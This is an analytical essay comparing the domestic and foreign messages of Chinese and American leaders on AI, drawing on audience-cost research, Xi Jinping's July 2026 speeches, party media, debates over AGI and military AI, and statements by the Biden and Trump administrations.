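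The Chinese government has good ways to avoid public disapproval when it backs down. In Weiss and Dafoe's *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of vague threats that the government did not carry out. They also approved more when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested five strategies a Chinese leader could use when making concessions in a territorial dispute, including citing the harm conflict would do to China's development and accepting UN mediation. Four of the five raised approval above the level for conceding without such a strategy, according to a summary of their 2015 experiment by the Rising Powers Initiative, an American research programme on Asian powers' foreign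 policy.

Most of this research concerns governments that talked tough and then did too little. A government that broke a promise of restraint on AI would be doing more than it had said, and nationalists might well applaud. The peacekeeping survey is closer to this case because it involves a promise rather than a threat, but there too the government did less than it had said. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Makito Takei suggesting that audience costs can also make reassurances credible. Other researchers have found mixed results on promises of peace.

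### Losing credibility abroad

Even if audience costs exist, they can influence only a rival who knows about them. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about an unnamed country that wanted the United States to remove a military base from a neighbouring state. Some read that its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while others read that the leader made no threat. Respondents expected the leader's approval among his own people to be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The expected drop was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. A threat also made an attack seem more likely, by similar amounts for both types of government.

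If officials think as these respondents did, American analysts should not dismiss a public Chinese commitment just because China holds no competitive elections. But the respondents were ordinary citizens who read a short invented story that told them plainly what each leader had said and done. Takei and colleagues cite research by Keren Yarhi-Milo, who found that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. So whether a leader finds a contradiction has little effect on their trust in a rival they already think is lying.

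A rival can also punish a contradiction directly, without help from the other country's public. It can demand stricter inspection, leave talks or ignore the next assurance. A government that expects to need the rival's trust again therefore has a reason to be honest. An alert about a dangerous AI incident, for example, is useful only if the other side believes it. If Washington learns that a government described its plans one way to American officials and another way to its own generals, it may mistake a true warning from that government for a trick.

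Patell and Guest explain why this penalty might fail in the case that matters most. Governments punish each other through repeated dealings, but a state with an overwhelming lead in AI might no longer need anyone's cooperation, which they call the power shift problem. Its intentions may also change, because new people take office or because power alters what the old ones want, which they call the type shift problem. Even if a leader honestly says the same thing at home and abroad today, that is weak evidence of what a different president would do with much stronger systems. They do think the penalty is unlikely to disappear, since even a dominant country might prefer to be admired.

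### Costly signals in AI

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) is one of the earlier attempts to apply these ideas to AI. It took its four kinds of signal from the scholarly literature, and Patell and Guest trace the division to a 2021 work by Quek. The report's three case studies cover military AI and autonomy, governments' promotion of "democratic AI" that respects civil liberties, and private companies' release of large language models.

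Washington's message about democratic AI can backfire. Saying that American AI embodies human rights may cause a rift with partners who don't share those principles, and it risks charges of hypocrisy if American conduct falls short. CSET also notes that companies send signals alongside governments, and that compatible messages from both can make a commitment more credible. Conflicting messages presumably make it less credible. A minister's promise of caution loses force if the country's leading laboratory then announces a race, even if the minister has said the same thing to every audience.

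Patell and Guest test the four kinds of signal against a harder problem, a government that might be feigning restraint until it has a decisive lead. Sunk costs are a poor signal in this case. Suppose a restrained government would gain 6 from keeping its rival calm, and an aggressive one would gain 10 because calm gives it time to achieve dominance. The rival learns nothing from a testing centre that costs 4, since both governments would pay for it. If the centre costs 8, only the aggressive government would pay. Installment costs have the same defect, because the government pays them whether or not it keeps its word.

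Tying hands works better in principle, since the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its promise. But the penalty would have to exceed what even a very aggressive government expected to gain. Reducible costs could be made larger. Patell and Guest discuss an escrow arrangement in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it honoured a commitment. This would not depend on angry voters, though it has little precedent and the sums might have to be enormous. Patell and Guest expect that several measures together might reassure an adversary where any one would fail, particularly if the adversary is unsure whether the feared advantage is possible.

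### Telling the hawks

A leader who announces limits at home faces objections at once. In China, those objections would come from more than a fringe. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss compared five surveys and found Chinese attitudes more hawkish than dovish, according to the Rising Powers Initiative. Internet users and elites were even more likely than others to want the government to rely on military strength. In the United States, Patell and Guest thought it necessary to answer the objection that reassuring adversaries is an undue concession. They reply that restraint would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely, and that Washington at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

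A leader's willingness to anger hawks is weak evidence of sincerity. The anger works like a sunk cost, since sincere leaders and pretenders both face it, and a pretender may be more willing to bear it because a calm rival is worth more to him. As in the two-audience model, the better test is whether the home side slows down, which hurts only a leader who wants to race. Analysts would therefore learn more from changes in budgets or licensing after the speech than from how much hawks complain about it.

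If the Chinese government can win approval by presenting a pause as a step towards later success, as the Chinese experiments suggest, then telling the public about restraint carries little political risk, and a rival should treat it as weaker evidence that the restraint is sincere. The justification may still be true. A government can accept a limit because it expects to do better in the long run, and it would have good reason to say so at home.

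### Who hears both messages?

A government faces these penalties only if someone compares what it said at home with what it said abroad. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, asks how citizens learn that a policy is bad. They depend on politicians, who may have partisan reasons to mislead them, and on news media, which may be mistaken or biased. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably find out whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded.

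The people best placed to compare AI statements differ in what they can do with a contradiction:

- **Translators** see the wording of both versions, and official ones help to create the differences. An outside translator can publish a comparison, but a careless rendering can also produce a contradiction that was never there.
- **Foreign correspondents** can report what a government says in both languages. Their stories reach the rival's public easily, and reach the government's own public only if someone there can read them.
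- **Intelligence services** may know about private orders as well as speeches, so they can detect divergence that no reader of newspapers would. They usually tell only their own leaders, which may change policy without embarrassing anyone in public.
- **Legislators** in the United States can question officials under oath and withhold money. They punish what they dislike, however, and a hawkish committee is more likely to attack a soft promise made abroad than a broken one.
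- **Chinese readers** have to get past censorship. Li and Chen cite a study of the Chinese internet which found that censors tolerated even explicit criticism of leaders, but not posts that could set off collective action. Citizens can therefore complain about a contradiction they know of, and may never learn of it.

China's domestic media almost entirely left out Hu Jintao's remark to Robert Gates about the J-20 flight, so people in China had little chance to think less of him for it. The American side could compare the two accounts, and any harm to Hu was to his credibility abroad.

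Some governments want foreigners to notice what they say at home. Chubb and Wang point out in *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs* (2023) that domestic propaganda can mobilise allies at home or signal to foreign audiences, and that scholars have too often treated such explanations as competing. A fierce editorial about American chip controls may be meant for Washington as much as for Chinese readers, which would make it a poor guide to what officials tell each other.

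None of this research examines a leader caught giving different accounts of AI at home and abroad, so it leaves open whether any leader has been punished for doing so. To show this, a historian would need both statements, evidence that the people able to punish the leader knew of both, and a loss such as a defeated bill, a refused agreement or a fall in approval. The historian would also have to show that the contradiction, and not dislike of the policy, caused the loss. Snyder and Borghard found the evidence from military crises insufficient on this last point.

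## What do China's leaders say about AI at home, and what do they say abroad?

On 8 July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke to China's leading scientists in the Great Hall of the People in Beijing, at a meeting that combined the national science prizes with the assemblies of the country's two academies. Nine days later he opened the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, which drew more than 1,400 Chinese and foreign guests. Because Xi gave both speeches, differences between them can't come from the speaker's rank, as they did when Chinese columnists attacked the American pivot more angrily than Chinese diplomats did.

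The two speeches are still an imperfect comparison. Foreign academicians sat in the Beijing audience, and Xi welcomed them by title. In Shanghai he was talking to "both the nation and the world", as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies observed in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists. The Beijing speech also covered science as a whole, while the Shanghai speech covered only AI. Even so, the Beijing speech was clearly the one meant to instruct Chinese readers. Beijing Normal University's *理论学习周报* (2026), a "theory study weekly" that the university's propaganda department compiles for staff, reprinted it in full as its first item.

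### The speeches of 8 and 17 July

The table shows what Xi said on six themes, with the key Chinese phrases. The Shanghai column follows the bilingual text of Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026).

| Theme | To scientists, 8 July | To the AI conference, 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| National strength | Science is increasingly a country's 核心竞争力 ("core competitiveness") | AI is an engine of world growth and should not be one country's "solo performance" |
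| Self-reliance | 高水平科技自立自强 ("high-level self-reliance and self-strengthening" in science and technology) | No mention |
| Safety | AI is a 双刃剑 ("double-edged sword"); technology must be 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") | AI must be 安全可控 and remain a "trusted tool" |
| Loss of control | No mention | Measures against 失控 ("loss of control") must keep improving |
| Openness | Recruit talented people from abroad; no mention of open source | 开源开放 ("open source and openness") |
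| Rule-making | Raise China's 话语权 ("discourse power") in making international rules | A framework based on consensus, with an important role for the United Nations |

Xi boasted on both occasions. He told the scientists that China was becoming a "pioneer and leader" in world science, and that its research spending had reached 2.8% of the economy in 2025, passing the average of the OECD's mostly rich members for the first time. He listed AI first among the frontier fields for major national projects. In Shanghai he put the core industries of China's "smart economy" at more than 1 trillion yuan, but he presented the success as something to share, promising developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and saying that 30 countries would get a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

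Competition between countries is missing from the Shanghai speech, though even in Beijing Xi named no rival and came no closer to the theme than "core competitiveness". Cai Qi, who sits with him on the party's seven-man Politburo Standing Committee, was blunter when he addressed the science association's congress. He spoke of "intense and complex" competition between major countries (大国博弈) and urged scientists to show a "spirit of struggle" (斗争精神), according to the translation in *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, from Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter on the party's main paper. Cai ranks below Xi, so his remarks should not be compared directly with the Shanghai speech, but they do show what a senior leader thought suitable for scientists that week.

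In Shanghai, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but American controls on chip exports are the obvious target. The Beijing speech contains no similar complaint.

The two speeches are most alike on safety. In Beijing, Xi called for risk assessment, "monitoring and early warning" (监测预警) and emergency response. In Shanghai, he called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in almost the same words. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift in the two speeches together, because Chinese leaders used to mention safety only briefly, at the end. Safety was still the last of six points in Beijing, but it was the second of four in Shanghai.

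Matching words can also have different meanings. 安全 means both "safety" and "security". 可控 ("controllable") is even looser. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. A Chinese ministry could therefore obey an order to make AI "safe and controllable" by tightening censorship or replacing foreign chips, neither of which would address the concern that an AI system might ignore its operators.

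The phrase 失控 ("loss of control") is harder to read in those ways, which is why analysts noticed it. Arcesati calls the Shanghai speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI specifically. She doubts this shows that he shares the worry of AI safety researchers abroad that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. She thinks the best clue that he might is his distinction between "inherent" (内生) and "secondary" (衍生) risks, since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. Nine days earlier, he did not mention loss of control when he addressed Chinese scientists, some of whom build such systems.

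Xi praised open source in Shanghai, where a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had timed the release of its powerful Kimi K3 model for the conference. The scientists heard instead about protecting intellectual property and securing China's own supply of high-end instruments and scientific data. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees the praise as a commercial strategy, since cheap open models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some of these models. If it does, the Shanghai message on openness will be the first of the two that China's conduct contradicts.

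The contrast between what Xi says at home and abroad is clearest on rule-making. At home, he wanted China to have more "discourse power" (话语权), the ability to get its own terms and proposals accepted, and in the same sentence he asked for wide publicity for "Chinese solutions" (中国方案). At the conference, he spoke of consensus and announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, had come into being in Shanghai. These statements don't contradict each other, since any government may want rules made by consensus and also want more influence over that consensus. But the conference speech left out the ambition he had expressed at home.

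### What changes in English

The official English translation of Xi's Shanghai speech differs slightly from the Chinese. In Chinese, he said that China always puts development and security on an equal footing (发展和安全并重). The translation has China laying "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which makes security a priority instead of one of two equal goals. He later credited China with a steady supply of "Chinese solutions", the same phrase used in the Beijing speech, but in English this becomes only "been contributing steadily". The translation fully preserves the warning about loss of control and the promise of human control.

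Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), leaves out more of the Beijing speech. It omits the call for discourse power and the remark about core competitiveness, as one would expect if Xinhua wanted to reassure foreign readers. But it also omits the "double-edged sword" line, which would have pleased foreigners who worry about AI, and it puts self-reliance in its first sentence, which would not reassure them. Lack of space may explain all three omissions, since the report is a news summary of a long speech.

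At a party meeting in April 2025, Xi described AI as a possible 国际公共产品, an "international public good", which Xinhua's English report mistranslated as a "global" public good. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the "global" phrase to be borrowed directly from a statement by international AI safety researchers in Venice, and saw it as a possible basis for shared rules. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk checked the Chinese and disagreed, arguing that the researchers meant that safety benefits everyone, whereas Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, in a passage on helping poorer countries. The contributor also thought "international" was the more telling word because it suggests deals between particular nations. The official English version of the 2026 speech uses the correct translation, "international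 public goods".

### What Xi tells the Politburo

Politburo study sessions are closer than speeches to direct instruction from Xi to his officials. According to ChinaTalk, they usually last two hours, most of it a lecture. Party staff and the chosen expert prepare the lecture for months, with as many as three dress rehearsals. Officials learn what the leader thinks, and later policy documents sometimes quote his remarks, but the sessions rarely produce new policy.

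The session of 25 April 2025 was the second on AI, after one in October 2018, and the computer vision specialist Zheng Nanning gave the lecture. Xi called for an "independent and controllable" (自主可控) base of AI chips and software, which here plainly means one free from foreign suppliers. He also wanted China to "seize the initiative and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势). The published summary also includes a paragraph on safety. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, told DigiChina that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented". They said the wording on monitoring, early warning and emergency response was also new in a document of this kind, though earlier Chinese guidelines had mentioned similar mechanisms.

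Both pieces of safety language later appeared in statements to foreign audiences. China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, and its opening describes "unprecedented opportunities" alongside "unparalleled risks and challenges" (English text in Geopolitechs, 2025). Xi used the list of monitoring, warning and response in his own Shanghai speech a year later. Loss of control may also have moved from domestic to foreign statements. Arcesati reports that Xi had raised it at a January 2026 study session on future industries, though in remarks about new technologies in general.

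Chinese leaders talked about AI safety to party officials, who might act on it, before raising it with foreigners. This counts against the idea that they made up the safety talk for a foreign audience. It doesn't mean the officials were supposed to slow anything down, and the same summary includes an instruction to win the advantage.

Chinese leaders have used competitive language at home for even longer. In its 2017 plan for AI, the State Council, China's cabinet, described the technology as a "new focus of international competition" (国际竞争的新焦点). At the 2018 study session, Xi called AI a strategic lever for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. In his *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference* (2024), delivered in June, he pressed scientists for more self-sufficiency because relations with other powers had become "complex", but also promised that China would go on leading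 in international scientific cooperation. All these texts are public, and several have been translated into English, so Xi's omission of this language in Shanghai can have misled only people who don't read Chinese policy.

### What party media tell Chinese readers

The party does not reserve its cooperative message for foreigners, since it also prints a great deal of it in Chinese. On 14 July 2026, between the two speeches, *People's Daily* ran a long article by Huan Yu Ping (2026), a collective pen name, on why the world should govern AI together. It contrasts "oil thinking" (石油思维), which treats data and computing power as scarce goods to hoard, with "water-flow thinking" (水流思维), which treats AI as something to share. The article told Chinese readers that China opposes using AI to seek hegemony, that it opposes "small circles" (小圈子) that shut others out, and that no country can escape AI's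 risks alone.

In a commentary a month earlier, the paper had called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States and rejected the idea of an "AI Iron Curtain". Tian (2026), in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, took this as one of Beijing's clearest statements yet of where AI fits in the relationship. The commentary also attacked "some people" in the United States for seeing AI through a "zero-sum mentality" and restricting chips, cloud computing and investment. It followed Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, so it may also have been aimed at American readers.

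The front page of 17 August put the two messages side by side, in columns of almost identical design under one red heading, according to China Media Project (2026), which studies Chinese media. On the left, the paper praised AI at home as beneficial, safe and fair. On the right, it praised China's help to the Global South, under a quotation from Xi's Shanghai speech. David Bandurski, the project's director, reads both columns as claims about the wisdom of the leadership. He points out that neither leaves room for citizens to object, as communities in the United States and Europe have objected to data centres.

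His reading weakens the cooperative articles as evidence. If Chinese readers take them as praise for the party, they learn nothing about what their own laboratories may have to give up. Still, the foreign message has reached the home audience. China Information News (2026), a paper run by the national statistics bureau, carried the Shanghai themes five days after the speech. The newsletter Pekingnology (2026) reported that *People's Daily* also interviewed Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University expert on AI governance, about the risks.

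The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, shows most clearly what "human control" means to domestic readers. *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Forever Be Humanity's Tool"), an essay it published on 15 July, two days before the Shanghai speech, quotes Xi's line about the double-edged sword and warns against placing algorithms on a pedestal (Wen Ping, 2026). Wen Ping, another pen name, worries that people will stop judging for themselves, that workers will become appendages of data-labelling systems, and that algorithms nobody can question will decide who gets opportunities. Wen Ping's remedies are laws, ethical review from research through to use, and penalties for companies that abuse the technology.

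Arcesati noted, apparently about the same essay, that this idea of control is wider than the one AI safety researchers use. Wen Ping does not discuss systems that escape their operators, and insists on not being against technology. The proposed limits would apply to platforms and developers. The state would give up nothing, so the limits amount to control over companies rather than restraint. The same issue of the journal carried Qiushi's *Win the Tough Battle to Build a Science and Technology Power* (2026), a commentary on the Beijing speech whose title presents technological development as a battle.

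A *People's Daily* commentary on that speech, reprinted by Beijing Normal University, has a similar emphasis. It lists all six of Xi's points but explains only two, on joining science with industry and on training young scientists. It gives the title of the safety point without explaining it. Officials who take their cues from such articles would conclude that the urgent job is to meet the 2035 target, nine years away.

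Below the leadership, the message is cruder. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, expected the talks to produce a few toothless clauses on risk, and accused the Americans of seeking rules that would lock other countries into a permanent disadvantage. *Global Times* wrote on 26 July that American "panic makes sense". Only a week earlier, it had used a press-release service to send foreign newsrooms *Facing the questions of the AI era* (2026), which describes the world as looking to China for solutions.

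Alice Miller's rule that nothing in *Global Times* is authoritative applies to all of this commentary, which is evidence of what the authorities tolerate. It could also be useful to them in two ways. Readers who think the Americans came begging will see little reason to make concessions. But if a leader did want to make a concession, a month of articles about how badly the other side needed the deal might make it easier.

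### A suspicious reading and a benign one

A suspicious reader would notice that China's leaders spoke to scientists, whom China needs in order to compete, about competitiveness, self-reliance and struggle, but to foreigners about a "symphony of international cooperation". In the two-audience model, a government that intends to race and can address each audience separately would do this. The warning about loss of control also came at a convenient time, while China was recruiting members for a new organisation. Lu points out that as Chinese models catch up with American ones, China's leaders have more to gain from showing that they share foreign concerns. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

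Most of this could have a benign explanation. Leaders in any country exhort scientists at prize ceremonies. The push for self-reliance has a clear defensive cause, the American chip controls that began in 2022, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that Chinese leaders probably see falling behind in AI as a threat to their existence. They used the safety language in domestic meetings before they used it abroad. Party newspapers then gave Chinese readers the cooperative message at length, which would have been unnecessary if the aim were to deceive only foreigners.

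Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, thinks American policymakers will dismiss much of Xi's Shanghai speech, but that they were never its target. In her view, its promises of training, weather warnings and respect for different cultures were meant for countries without leading AI laboratories. She also doubts that China will keep those promises, and cannot imagine Beijing applying its respect for cultural diversity to Taiwan's effort to build its own language model. Comparing two speeches cannot settle whether she is right about that.

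Both readers can overlook how little Xi promised. In Shanghai he said that AI must stay under human control and that China would make it gallop "with both speed and stability". He did not offer to delay a system, cap its computing power or give up a use. The only limits he asked for would stop other governments from citing national security to restrict trade in AI. The home and foreign messages largely match on safety and differ in emphasis on competition. He did not promise restraint in either speech, so the two do not conflict on it.

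Schaefer expects stricter testing of Chinese models before release, but that would count as restraint only if it held back models the government itself wanted.

### Does Beijing want artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Some American companies say openly that they are trying to build it. If Beijing is also trying, Xi is withholding the most important thing he could disclose by not mentioning AGI abroad. Otherwise, a Chinese promise not to build AGI would give up nothing, so it would not count as restraint.

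Much of the dispute is over the Chinese word 通用. 通用人工智能 is the standard translation of "artificial general intelligence", but 通用 also means "general-purpose", so the term can describe either a machine that equals the human mind or a chatbot that can write both letters and code. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, according to a summary of its meeting. Translating the term as "AGI" made the leadership sound as if it had joined a race, while "general-purpose AI" made it sound interested in a useful new product.

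Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes the case that the ambition is real. Its evidence runs from the centre to the provinces:

- The State Council's 2017 plan set theoretical work on 通用人工智能 as a research goal.
- In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose director, Song-Chun Zhu, wants to build agents with core human cognitive abilities.
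- In 2023 the city's policy measures called for "new paths" to 通用人工智能, through robots and through systems modelled on the brain.
- In April 2025 Shanghai defined subfields of the same goal.
- In August 2025 the State Council's "AI+" plan set targets for AI across the economy for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

In this account, the spread of everyday AI and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) support each other. Applications bring money and political legitimacy, and frontier research brings independence from the United States. The emphasis on applications in official speeches is therefore not evidence that leaders don't care about AGI.

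The Beijing institute and the city's measures are hard to explain as mere interest in useful software, but the national documents are much weaker evidence. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry discussed 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", as distinct from models for particular industries, and the Jamestown analysis counts this as AGI. None of the phrases the analysis quotes from the "AI+" plan contains the term. The analysis also states that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not yet use 通用人工智能 by name, although its own quotation from the 2017 plan contains those characters. In Anhui province, officials organised a national competition for "general AI" with over 300 teams, and some winners could get subsidies if they set up locally. That looks more like a contest for useful products than an effort to build human-level AI.

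The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story of a shared race powerful but misleading, and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. The April 2025 study session fits this view. Helen Toner of CSET noted that its summary mentions neither AGI nor large language models, and that the lecturer came from an older branch of the field. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that Beijing hopes to win by spreading AI use across the economy. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, made a similar argument in June 2026, saying that China's advantage had never been in building the largest model.

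An omission from a summary is weak evidence, though, because the party decides what goes into it. Toner limited her point to what the leadership shows an external audience, and only suggested that this might reflect its private thinking. ChinaTalk's contributor called the session "a continuation of ambiguity". Xi did not emphasize AGI, but he wanted national planning of computing power, which a push for AGI would also need. Costigan thought the leadership would tacitly accept AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. This seems the most plausible of these positions, and it implies that the leadership has made no firm decision that it could be hiding behind different messages at home and abroad.

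Chinese academics and executives can talk about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, to both Chinese and foreign audiences, but Xi does not talk about it to either. On the day he spoke in Shanghai, a forum at the same conference launched the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), a Fudan University report on superintelligence. The head of the Chinese company Alibaba said in 2025 that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

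The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can be translated as either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". If a municipal plan uses the term and a speech by Xi does not, translating it as "AGI" will make the plan look like evidence of a hidden programme, while "general-purpose AI" will make the two documents look consistent.

### Soldiers and diplomats

Xi did not mention weapons in either speech. On military AI, the home message comes from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the foreign message from Chinese diplomats at the United Nations, so comparing them means comparing institutions as well as audiences.

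Chinese military writers expect a shift to "intelligentised" warfare (智能化战争), in which AI is used throughout sensing, planning and fighting, much as computer networks are now. In his report to the 2022 party congress, Xi endorsed this direction and told the armed forces to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Some officers have gone much further. In 2017 Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the PLA, described Chinese military writing about a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds and commanders have to leave many decisions to machines.

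Meanwhile, Chinese diplomats sounded cautious. In April 2018, at UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, the Chinese delegation supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked major countries in particular to be prudent and not to seek absolute military advantage.

The details of China's proposal remove most of the apparent conflict between the two sets of statements. An army that expects to hand decisions to machines could not accept a ban on all weapons that make them, but the ban China proposed was narrower. The Chinese delegation wanted to ban use, and left countries free to develop and produce the weapons. In a working paper for the same talks, China also listed five features of the weapons it had in mind: they would be lethal, operate without any human control during the whole task, be impossible to stop after launch,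 kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would fall outside the description.

China may have designed a ban to embarrass the United States, which opposed one, while leaving the PLA's plans untouched. Or the government may really fear uncontrollable weapons and have started with the worst kind because others might agree to prohibit it. The wording fits either explanation. Either way, the government did not hide the PLA's interest in intelligentised war from foreigners. It wrote in its 2019 defence white paper, published in English as well as Chinese, that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon".

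The officers who wrote about a singularity do not necessarily represent the whole army. Individual authors in military journals speculate and have no authority to set policy. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI and found that defence experts worried about poor data, unreliable systems and the risk of unintended escalation. If commanders share those worries, they have their own reasons to keep people in charge of weapons, and China's diplomats can promise human control without asking the army to give up anything it wants.

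## What do American leaders say about AI at home, and what do they say abroad?

Xi Jinping gives a few prepared speeches on AI each year, and the party decides which summaries the public sees. Donald Trump talks about AI to reporters, on television and on his social media platform, sometimes several times a day. Beijing can follow all of it, but it is hard to decide which of the many American statements to believe. The Biden administration spoke more carefully, so its record is easier to interpret.

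### The Biden years

On 16 September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, addressed the Special Competitive Studies Project, a bipartisan American group that works on technological rivalry with China. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He also said that export controls could hurt adversaries, and that sanctions had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in its military equipment. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

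The aim applied to chips, and Sullivan did not say that America would refuse limits on AI itself. But companies train advanced AI on those chips, so a very large lead in chips would probably bring a lead in AI. He listed AI among the technologies in which leadership was "a national security imperative".

In April 2023, Sullivan responded to Chinese complaints by calling the controls "tailored measures" and denying that they were a "technology blockade". This was consistent with the earlier speech under the administration's slogan, "small yard, high fence", which meant restricting few technologies but restricting those tightly. But a foreigner who heard only the word "tailored" would not have learned how large a lead Washington wanted.

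Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, offers a closer comparison because she spoke to a mixed audience and a domestic one within about a month. In November 2023 she shared a stage with a Chinese vice-minister at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models, and Raimondo argued that competing nations could still look for common solutions. In December she told a defence forum in California that China must not get America's most advanced chips. Her emphasis changed with the audience, but Beijing knew when she spoke at Bletchley that she had already tightened the chip controls.

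On safety, the administration gave both audiences much the same message, though it showed little restraint. Two days before the summit, Biden signed an order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. When he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, he was repeating a rule that the Pentagon had published in 2022.

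Trump revoked Biden's AI order when he returned to office. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he then waited more than 16 months before issuing a fuller order of his own. Foreigners could infer something about Biden's intentions from his consistency, but nothing about what his successor would do.

### The same race at home and abroad

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He argued that worrying about safety would not win the future. He also warned other countries against relying on authoritarian governments for their AI infrastructure, with a Chinese vice-premier among the delegates. The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, which China signed.

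The administration gave Americans the same message in July, in an AI plan for federal agencies titled *Winning the Race*. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any central control of AI by international bodies. He said so again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

In September 2025, Trump made one cooperative offer to the UN, an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The system would have placed no limits on AI itself.

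What American leaders said at home and abroad matched most closely in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, and several rival executives agreed. Trump responded the next day at his golf resort in Ireland, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported. On the 14th he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage in Los Angeles, and told him that fears of an AI takeover were "a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

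Trump told foreign governments nearly the same thing at the UN General Assembly eight days later. He attributed warnings about AI to the people behind "the Russia hoax" and said of the technology, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", as Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reported. He also promised to monitor AI through the Department of Justice. He had already claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies in his post of the 14th, so this promise was not a concession made only to foreign governments.

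Trump's talk of an AI race carried some political risk at home. The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) described voters of both parties as increasingly alarmed about data centres taking farmland and water and raising electricity bills. Candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from the projects before the November midterm elections, but Trump kept supporting them, which makes it harder to dismiss his words as electioneering. However, he was also speaking to investors, who wanted to hear that nothing would slow down, and share prices slipped on the prospect of a slower AI build-out.

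### The autumn of 2026

The cases became difficult when Washington also started offering cooperation. The table lists the main statements, including the parts that reports often quoted separately.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Against limits | In favour of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Trump, to reporters in Ireland | "whoever wins AI, wins" | "we can put guardrails" |
| 21 September | Bessent, New York | | Proposed a notification mechanism with China |
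| 22 September | Trump, UN General Assembly | "not rein it in" | Monitoring by the Justice Department |
| 24 September | Trump, social media | Leave SI "exactly where it is" | "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" |
| 24 September | Trump, beside Xi at the White House | | Today's decisions can promote "peace and prosperity" |
| 8 November | Trump, CBS television | No rules that leave America in "a deep second position" | "I don't mind guardrails" |
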